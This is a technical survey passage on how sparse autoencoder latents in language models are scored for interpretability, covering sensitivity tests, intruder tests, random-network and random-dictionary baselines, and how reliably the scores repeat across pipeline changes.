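A low auto-interpretability score can have two causes. Suppose a latent has the explanation "harmful requests" but fires on only half of them. It may respond reliably to requests about weapons, in which case the latent is fine and the explanation is too broad. Or it may miss harmful requests of every kind for no clear reason, in which case a better explanation won't raise the score.

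Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that a mismatch between a feature and its explanation matters more for latents than for neurons. A neuron is part of the model, so a mismatch means the explanation is wrong. A latent is an approximation that the SAE learned, so a mismatch can also mean that the approximation is poor.

A latent may also get a low score because the pipeline uses only its inputs. The latent that makes a model produce words about reputation had a detection score of 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring for such cases, which involves steering the model with the latent and measuring how much the resulting text helps a judge predict the explanation. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than latents with high ones.

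A high score is ambiguous too, because a judge could predict a latent's firing perfectly from an explanation that names two unrelated things, such as "tennis scenes and aquariums". Puri and colleagues explicitly allow for this, since their tests check only whether the explanation covers everything the unit responds to. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), who use the auto-interpretability score to compare SAE designs in *Beyond Redundancy*, treat it as a measure of monosemanticity and write that a high score means the latent "represents a single, coherent concept". But the score measures how well a particular explanation works for a particular judge, so a polysemantic latent with two simple meanings can score higher than a monosemantic one whose meaning is hard to put into words.

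### Testing sensitivity with new text

Tian and colleagues measured a latent's sensitivity without using a written explanation. They collected 15 short passages on which the latent fired and had a language model write ten similar texts. Sensitivity was the share of the new texts on which the latent fired. When they added written explanations to the model's instructions, the new texts activated the latents less often, apparently because some explanations were too general.

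They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. However, of the 1,347 with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Those 82 are only 6 percent of the high-scoring latents, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study as showing that most interpretable latents have poor sensitivity.

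Each latent was tested on ten texts, so some of the 82 could have scored low through bad luck. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has about a 3 percent chance of firing on five texts or fewer, and less than a one in 10,000 chance of firing on two or fewer. Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the other 23.

The new texts might also have been poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79 percent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the originals and only one as unrelated. They rated 83 percent of real activating passages "indistinguishable".

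Absorption is one known cause of such gaps. If a dictionary has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by keeping the mathematics latent off whenever the algebra latent fires. The mathematics latent then has an exception for algebra that can't be seen in its top examples. Larger dictionaries have more specialized latents, which may be one reason average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

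These averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or that often stopped firing when a passage was cut to about 20 tokens. In the million-latent SAEs, this removed 79 percent of the latents. Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, so it is a useful addition to an auto-interpretability score but can't replace it.

### Competition in TopK autoencoders

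In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a different cause of low sensitivity in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents on each input. They checked whether latents that fired on a text still fired on a paraphrase of it. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, they varied k and dictionary width separately. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs.

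| What varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

They attribute the decline to crowding at the cutoff. When k is large, the lowest-ranked latents that are kept score only slightly higher than the ones just below the cutoff, so a small change in wording can reverse their order. In one case, a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content moved a latent from 128th place, the last one kept, to 155th. Among the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94 percent dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest above it. A larger k also improved the SAE's reconstruction, so a researcher looking only at reconstruction error would have chosen the less reliable SAE.

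This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active latents. But they averaged over all the latents that passed their filters, and their largest SAEs use a separate threshold for each latent, so the number of latents active on each token is not fixed. The word "rare" is also misleading. In an SAE with a million latents and about 100 active at a time, the average latent fires on one token in 10,000. The "rare" latents in the TopK study fire at least 50 times as often.

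The fixed range of 0.5 to 5 percent is another difficulty, because raising k makes latents fire more often on average. The range therefore covers relatively active latents when k is small and relatively inactive ones when k is large. This could explain some of the decline, but it can't easily explain all of it, because widening the dictionary has the opposite effect on which latents the range covers, and it barely changed sensitivity.

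Huang, Jiang and colleagues also added a training penalty that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The penalty raised sensitivity by only 1.7 points in a Qwen model and had no clear effect in a Gemma model.

### Finding the intruder

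Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the explanation from the interpretability score as well. A judge sees five short passages. The latent fires on four of them, all at about the same strength, and the judge has to pick out the fifth. A random guess is right 20 percent of the time. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*.

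The two researchers first did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model. They found the intruder in 65 percent of trials, and in 78 percent when the other four passages came from the strongest activations. Across latents, a language model's accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.84. Fuzzing scores correlated with the human results at 0.69 and detection scores at 0.50, but this comparison favors the intruder test because the humans did that task too.

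Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which the latent fired on all five passages, but at a different strength on one of them. If a latent only marks whether a concept is present, this intruder should be impossible to find. A judge found it 51 percent of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest. Many latents therefore respond to something different, or at least less clear, when they fire weakly, and an explanation based on top examples would miss this.

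Polysemantic latents can do well on the intruder test. Take a latent that fires equally often on tennis scenes and aquariums, and a judge that looks for a passage unlike all the others. The four genuine passages are all of one kind an eighth of the time and split two and two in three eighths of trials, and in both cases only the intruder stands out. In the remaining half, one genuine passage is also alone, and the judge has to guess between two. Its expected accuracy is

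1/8 + 3/8 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.75

which Paulo and Belrose would count as a high degree of interpretability.

A judge may also find the intruder for a trivial reason. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the test to Boltz-1, a model of protein structure, using short stretches of amino acids instead of text. A language model found the intruder in 34 percent of trials, and a simple rule based on which amino acids were present did better. In 5.8 percent of trials, the latent also fired somewhere in the supposed intruder, so those trials had no clear right answer. This happened in 22 of 24 trials for one latent, which was the main reason it looked uninterpretable.

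Paulo and Belrose's second method replaces the judge with a small model that turns passages into embeddings, and tests whether the passages that activate a latent are close together. This method is much faster, but its correlation with the human results was only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model responds to the whole passage and gives too little weight to the particular tokens that activate the latent.

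### Human experts scored below the pipeline

If the auto-interpretability score measures the quality of an explanation, careful experts should do well on it. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the reverse using Delphi, a software library that grew out of work by Paulo and colleagues.

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by reading Delphi's explanations of 50 latents, and judged that 19 had failed. Seven did not match the range of inputs on which the latent fired, and seven described the latent's inputs when the latent was really about the model's next word. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. They then built an AI agent that could test its own hypotheses about a latent, and asked interpretability researchers to explain the same latents by testing new texts and steering the model. The table shows average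 scores for 27 latents.

| Who wrote the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The embedding score measures how close an explanation is to the passages on which the latent fires, without requiring a judge to apply the explanation. The experts nearly matched the other two on this score, so almost all of the gap comes from the tests in which a language model has to follow the explanation.

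One latent fires on "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". The expert listed all three phrases and specified which word the latent responded to. This explanation got 59 percent on detection, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", got 97.5 percent. Another expert's explanation, that a latent predicts a next word related to applications, got 55 percent, while Delphi's description of the input got 85.5 percent.

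Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence that the latents themselves limit how high any explanation can score. The best score that any of the three methods achieved on each latent averaged 92 percent for latents that fire mostly on a single token and 77 percent for the most diffuse ones. Each group had only five latents, though, and such a limit would not explain why the experts did worse than Delphi on the same latents.

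A simpler reading is that detection and fuzzing reward explanations that are easy to apply. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it may have struggled with the qualifications in the experts' explanations. A stronger judge might close some of the gap, but Parkhamchuk and Payne did not test one. The claim that the experts' explanations were better also rests on their own criteria, which included covering edge cases and describing effects on the output. Detection and fuzzing give no credit for describing those effects, so an expert's correct explanation of what a latent does can score lower than a short description of the text around it.

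## High scores from random networks and random features

The explanation "the word 'small'" is very easy to apply, so if a latent fires on that word and nothing else, a judge can predict its activity almost perfectly. But an untrained network can also have latents like this, so their high scores may have little to do with training. Researchers can check this with a random baseline, as Luo and colleagues did when they looked for place cells in untrained networks. Some call it a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

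Suppose that 70 percent of the latents from a trained network score above 0.8, and so do 65 percent of those from a random network. We toss a coin to choose a network, draw a latent from it, and find that it scores above 0.8. The chance that it came from the trained network is

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.65) = 52 percent

which is hardly better than the coin toss. If only 5 percent of the random network's latents scored above 0.8, the chance would be 93 percent. The trained network's scores are the same in both cases, so without the baseline they can't show whether training made a difference.

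### Pythia models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They presented the work at ICLR in 2026. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which the later layers then process. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model:

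| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Before training | Random | Random |
| Fully re-randomized | Noise with the mean and variance of the learned values | The same kind of noise |
| Partly re-randomized | Learned | The same kind of noise |
| Noise control | New noise each time a token appears | Learned |

They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers of each version, with 32 latents active per token, and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and acted as the judge. The main score was the AUC for fuzzing, where random guessing gives 0.5.

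In the largest model, the curves for the trained version and the three random versions nearly overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. Detection gave a similar result. The random versions were also broadly closer to the trained model than the noise control was on measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

With 100 latents per SAE, the test could miss small differences. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.02, so the test could easily miss a real gap of 0.04 at one layer. But a gap that small would not help anyone judge a single latent.

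Given this result, a high auto-interpretability score alone does not establish that training produced a pattern. It also does not establish that the model uses the latent, because a random network predicts text very badly whatever its latents respond to. The result does not affect claims that a latent fires on X, or only on X, since a latent for "small" in a random network really does fire on "small".

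Auto-interpretability scores can also fail to distinguish a better dictionary from a worse one. In a smaller experiment, Heap and colleagues trained deliberately poor SAEs on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, with only twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse than the standard ones at reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions, but their auto-interpretability scores were about the same.

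### Why random networks have readable latents

Even a random embedding is consistent, because "small" gets the same list of numbers every time it appears. Most words are also rare, so any passage contains only a few of the many words it could contain. This gives the activations the sparse structure that an SAE looks for. If x is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by any table of weights W gives

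Wx = c₁(Wv₁) + c₂(Wv₂) + c₃(Wv₃) + …

Multiplying by W changes the features' directions but not their coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃, so an SAE trained on Wx can find the same features as one trained on x, as long as W keeps their directions distinct.

Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network that had one. They fed it both plain noise and artificial activations built from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. An SAE could encode the structured inputs much more sparsely than the noise. After the random network processed them, the difference was much smaller, because its outputs were fairly sparse for both. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve what is already there. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

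Sparsity alone can't produce a high fuzzing score, because an explanation works only if the latent depends on the text in some regular way. The score of the noise control, which removes the link between a token and its embedding, fell almost to chance even though its other weights were trained.

In the sampled latents, the regularity was usually a repeated token. In one random version of the largest model, a latent's top examples all contained the token "lat", in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Another latent fired on "Stark" in the names of a university town, a lighting company and the film character Tony Stark. The explainer described this second latent as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reader with only that explanation might think a random network had a concept of authority.

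### Token entropy as a measure of abstraction

Heap and colleagues had expected latents from the trained models to be more abstract, so they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Let p_v be the share of a latent's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token v. The token entropy is

H = −Σ p_v log₂ p_v

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits.

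This measure did distinguish trained from random networks. In the trained networks, average entropy rose from early to later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way.

High entropy isn't enough to show abstraction, since the noise control had the highest entropy and its latents made no sense. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted each latent's entropy against its fuzzing score. In the random networks, latents that fired on more kinds of token generally had worse explanations. The trained network also had some latents that fired on many kinds of token and still had explanations that worked, and these are the best candidates for something the network learned.

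Entropy can also miss learned features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports more than a hundred latents in one SAE that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing has an entropy near zero, although the model must recognize mathematical writing to compute the latent. Conversely, a latent for one word can have an entropy of up to 1 bit, instead of 0, if the model has separate tokens for the word's capitalized and lower-case forms.

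### Tests that did separate trained from random networks

Heap and colleagues credit Bricken and colleagues with showing that auto-interpretability scores distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The original results were more mixed. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model, trained an SAE on the result, and compared it with the SAE from the trained model in three ways:

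- **Predicting activations from an explanation.** The random model had the higher median score.
- **Predicting which next words a latent promotes.** The median accuracy was 74 percent for the trained model and 50 percent, the same as guessing, for the random one.
- **Human ratings.** These favored the trained model, but up to 3 of the 14 points depended on whether a latent's effect on the output made sense, which random weights could hardly satisfy.

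The random model did well on the first test because many of its latents fired on a single token. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained model scored higher, and those from the random model did about as well as polysemantic neurons.

The second test is the most informative of the three. An SAE learns from a layer's activations, without access to the weights after that layer. If a latent's effect on the next word matches an explanation of its inputs, the match must therefore come from the model. A high score is evidence that training produced the pattern and that the model can use it, but the test covers only a latent's direct effect on the output.

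Heap and colleagues found that random networks had lower auto-interpretability scores than trained ones when the models were small, such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia, but that the gap narrowed in larger models. The score therefore seems less able to distinguish trained networks from random ones in larger models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

Trained and random networks differed more clearly on board games. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues that found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way that words are, so a random network has less existing structure to pass on. The concepts may also be harder to read from a single token. A move can put a knight on f3, but whether the knight is still there ten moves later depends on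 the rest of the game. If so, a test based on properties of the whole context, such as the state of the board, would be hard for a random network to pass in any domain.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE, and reports higher scores in recent trained language models than in copies with random weights. The average score was 0.80 in the trained Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.61 in its random copy, 0.76 and 0.60 in Gemma 3 4B, and 0.84 and 0.68 in Mistral 7B. The study attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random layers. An open-ended search of the random models found only one candidate feature, which responded to tokens including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The study used only one set of random weights for each model.

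Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared a trained and a random GPT-2 by checking which latents reappeared when they retrained the SAE with a different random seed. Many latents reappeared in the trained model but few did in the random one, even though SAEs on the random model could still get high detection scores. One possible reason is that each run on the random model picked out a different selection of tokens, since GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents.

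Other researchers questioned how much the Pythia result should change anyone's mind about SAEs. In a LessWrong thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...*, one participant noted that the latents sampled from random networks were single-token ones, which are the easiest to explain. Another blamed the evaluation methods and predicted that latents from random networks would look much worse on inspection. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They say SAEs may be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs, and that they are criticizing the scores.

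### SAEs with random parts

A random baseline can also leave the model intact and randomize part of the SAE. This tests whether the SAE needed to learn anything about the model in order to score well. Klotz and colleagues' untrained SAEs, which some monosemanticity scores could barely tell from trained ones, were a test of this kind. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead let most of the SAE train normally and restricted one half of it. They used three restrictions:

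- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps the random direction it started with.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what a latent responds to stay random, while its threshold and decoder direction can change.

Korznikov and colleagues compared these with fully trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They used auto-interpretability, a probing test and an editing test. The probing test picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. The editing test swaps some latents' values between two inputs, for example to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

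In the main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, each restricted score comes from whichever variant did best on that test. The next table compares the variants of one SAE design, BatchTopK, in the middle layer of Gemma.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
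|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted SAE matched the trained one on every score. Picking the best restricted variant for each score is a reasonable way to test whether that score can rule out random parts, but it makes the SAEs look more alike overall than they are. Across models, layers and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE was run only three times, so the tests could easily have missed some real differences.

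Some of the ties in editing have a simpler cause, which is that an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, and such an edit scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in Llama and in the later of the two Gemma layers, so the near ties there mostly reflect edits that hardly worked for any SAE. The middle layer of Gemma is a real test, and the soft-frozen decoder did as well there as the trained one.

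### How much a restricted SAE can still learn

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature. If a latent starts at right angles to a feature and turns 37 degrees towards it, its cosine with the feature rises from 0 to 0.6, so "soft-frozen" latents can still learn a good deal.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match between a latent and the feature, but the latents can still match it partially. A better answer to the objection is their experiment with a tighter limit of 0.95, under which the same latent could reach a cosine of at most about 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to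 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

The encoder is a bigger problem for the comparison. It determines when a latent fires, and the auto-interpretability and probing scores depend on that. In two of the three variants the encoder can learn freely, so their high scores may come from what it learned. Only the frozen-encoder variant has latents that respond to random directions, and only about 30 percent of its BatchTopK latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7. The mean score for the soft-frozen BatchTopK latents was 0.88.

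Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5 percent of training, it explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, and most of its decoder directions had moved little. They suggest that SAEs mostly learn to combine nearly random directions. But their measurements of the directions' movement cover only the first tenth of training, and the directions could have moved much further after that.

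These results undermine claims that one dictionary is better than another when the evidence is a small difference in auto-interpretability or probing scores. If near-random decoder directions lower a score by only 0.02, a gain of 0.02 from a new design is weak evidence that its directions are better. The editing result also weakens the claim that the model uses a particular latent, because the test learns which latents to swap and can succeed by combining many directions that mean nothing individually. The results don't show whether the model's own training produced a pattern, because all the experiments used fully trained Gemma and Llama models.

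### Good reconstruction with few true features

Explained variance separated the trained and restricted SAEs in every comparison. Korznikov and colleagues also tested this score on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity. The features varied widely in how often they appeared, as they probably do in real text.

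All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Explained variance was therefore useless for choosing between these dictionaries.

Almost all the recovered features were common. At the frequencies used in this test, the most common 9 percent of features account for nearly 60 percent of all firings, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the rest. The median feature appears about once in 2,200 inputs and contributes very little to the total.

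In an easier version of the task, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered only 3, although it still explained about two thirds of the variance. The task was therefore solvable, and the failures depended on the SAE design. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, because on Gemma, restricted versions of TopK were again competitive with the fully trained one.

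### A finding that survives a random dictionary

A random baseline sometimes changes the explanation for a finding without refuting it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) detects supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) by comparing graphs built from SAE latents. The effect was 15.9 standard deviations beyond the usual variation between training runs. With 32,768 random directions, matched for sparsity, in place of the SAE, it was 16.4.

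The method detects a real change that fine-tuning makes to the activations. But a random dictionary, which needs no training, detected fine-tuning as well as the trained SAE did. The result is therefore not evidence that the SAE's latents correspond to anything in the model, and the study does not call the effect an "SAE signature" for this reason. The study tested only one random dictionary.

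## How far scores repeat and rank features consistently

Many of the gaps between trained and partly random SAEs were as small as 0.02 or 0.03. A gap of that size means little if remeasuring the same SAE changes its score by as much. Two papers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, examined how much scores change. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reran the auto-interpretability pipeline with small changes and found that the scores of single latents hardly repeat. Chanin audited the tests in *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite for comparing SAEs, and found that its auto-interpretability score repeats to within about half a percent.

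### Repeating the explanation pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues studied SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They scored roughly 100 to 270 latents at a time for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and changed one part of the pipeline while holding the rest fixed:

- the corpus, which was the Pile (the mixed text used to train the SAEs), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code
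- the draw, a random selection of 10 passages from the 100 that activate a latent most, repeated five times
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents measures how much a latent's score changes from run to run. If the latents' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each measurement adds error with the same standard deviation, the ICC is 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. ICC estimates can fall slightly below zero when the latents show no lasting differences. Each cell in the table gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

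| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Although fuzzing held up best across draws, it is the least stable score overall, and even a paraphrase reshuffles its ranking of latents. Part of the reason for this instability may be that fuzzing barely worked in this setup. Its averages were between 0.51 and 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the latents' scores differed little and modest noise was enough to hide the differences.

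Detection did better, but it used only ten passages on which the latent fired and ten on which it did not. One changed answer therefore moves a latent's score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between latents in the draw experiment. More passages would help. If errors are independent, averaging m draws turns an ICC of r into

mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

so detection would need 14 draws to reach 0.75 in Pythia and about 40 in Apertus. The 200 test passages per latent that Paulo and colleagues used are equivalent to about ten of these draws.

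### Stable averages, unstable rankings

The average detection score in Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, and between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora. Averages can stay this stable even when the ranking of latents changes. The ranking matters because many uses of SAEs start by picking a few latents to steer or inspect.

To check the ranking, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring latents under different conditions. They report the overlap as a multiple of the overlap expected by chance. In counts, two draws in Pythia shared on average less than one of their top ten latents for simulation, detection and purity, and about two for fuzzing. Paraphrasing the explanations changed the top ten much less. The original and paraphrased explanations shared about nine of the ten latents for detection, though only three for fuzzing. Detection scores come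 in steps of 0.05, so many latents tie, and the list also depends on how one breaks the ties.

Scores can differ between corpora without being wrong, because the corpora contain different text. A latent for legal phrases will rarely fire on computer code, for example. Some latents can't be scored on a given corpus at all. About a sixth of the Pythia latents that fired on the Pile never fired on the Wikipedia sample. Different content is a weaker explanation for disagreement between the Pile and C4, since both consist largely of general web text. Their top-ten lists for simulation still overlapped no more than chance.

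Not every average was stable. The averages for simulation and purity changed a great deal between draws:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Independent errors in roughly 240 latents would move the simulation average by only about 0.02. The two models' averages also rise and fall together, even though the models have different latents that fire on different passages. Something the two experiments shared, perhaps a random seed that fixed the order of the passages, probably shifted all the scores at once. The ICC for draws counts such a shift as error, so its near-zero values for simulation and purity make these scores look somewhat worse than they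 are. But a shared shift can't change a ranking, so it doesn't explain why the top-ten lists hardly overlapped.

For one Pythia latent, the variation in simulation score had little to do with the explanation. All five draws produced nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

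### Pipeline choices and SAE design

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU) and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. The table gives the percentages, again for Pythia and then Apertus.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
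| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

For every score, the four pipeline choices together account for far more of the variation than the design does. These shares cover only variation from the five listed sources and exclude differences between latents. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the estimates as approximate.

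The result is most damaging to comparisons between papers. If one study scores two SAEs with the same corpus, explainer and judge, a shift that affects both equally cancels out, but it does not cancel out when the scores come from different studies. The largest effect of SAE design in the table is for detection in Apertus, where the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 and the other two about 0.62. But in the explainer experiment, which also used the Pile and Gemini Flash, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.62. Comparing BatchTopK with the other two SAEs could therefore show a large advantage or none, depending on which experiment its score came from.

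### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin kept the pipeline fixed and ran each test with five random seeds on one SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. His audit covers six tests:

- Sparse probing detects concepts from a few latents, using five datasets.
- The sae-probes test does the same with 113 datasets.
- RAVEL is an editing test, which tries to change one fact without changing others.
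- The explanation score is a form of detection, averaged over 1,000 latents.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) remove latents and measure what happens to classifiers.

Suppose one score has a standard deviation of σ between seeds. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of σ√2. If we knew σ exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ only 5 percent of the time. Chanin had to estimate it from five runs, so he replaced 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

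smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

where s is the estimated standard deviation. For the explanation score, s is 0.004, so the threshold is 0.016. A researcher who runs the test once on each of two SAEs and gets 0.84 and 0.85 can't tell which is better.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
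| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the threshold is almost as large as the score. Repeating the test lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, three runs per SAE reduce the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.3, and five runs to about 1.5 (his text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula). The thresholds are approximate, because the noise varied up to about twofold between the four SAEs he tested.

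### Why an average can repeat when its parts do not

The two studies are compatible because Chanin's explanation score is an average over 1,000 latents, and independent errors mostly cancel in an average that large. When he scored the same 1,000 latents five times, the standard deviation of the average was 0.002. An error of about 0.06 per latent would produce this, since 0.06/√1,000 is about 0.002. With the same multiplier of 3.93, the scores of two latents would have to differ by about 0.25 before a researcher could rank them with confidence. This figure is rough, because it relies on only five runs and a rounded standard deviation, but it shows how a score can be fairly precise for comparing dictionaries and still be nearly useless for choosing between latents.

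Averaging reduces only errors that differ from latent to latent. A change of corpus or judge can shift every latent's score in the same direction, and scoring more latents won't reduce that shift. The threshold of 0.016 therefore applies only when both SAEs are scored with the same pipeline, not when one of the scores comes from someone else's paper.

### Similar SAEs and training seeds

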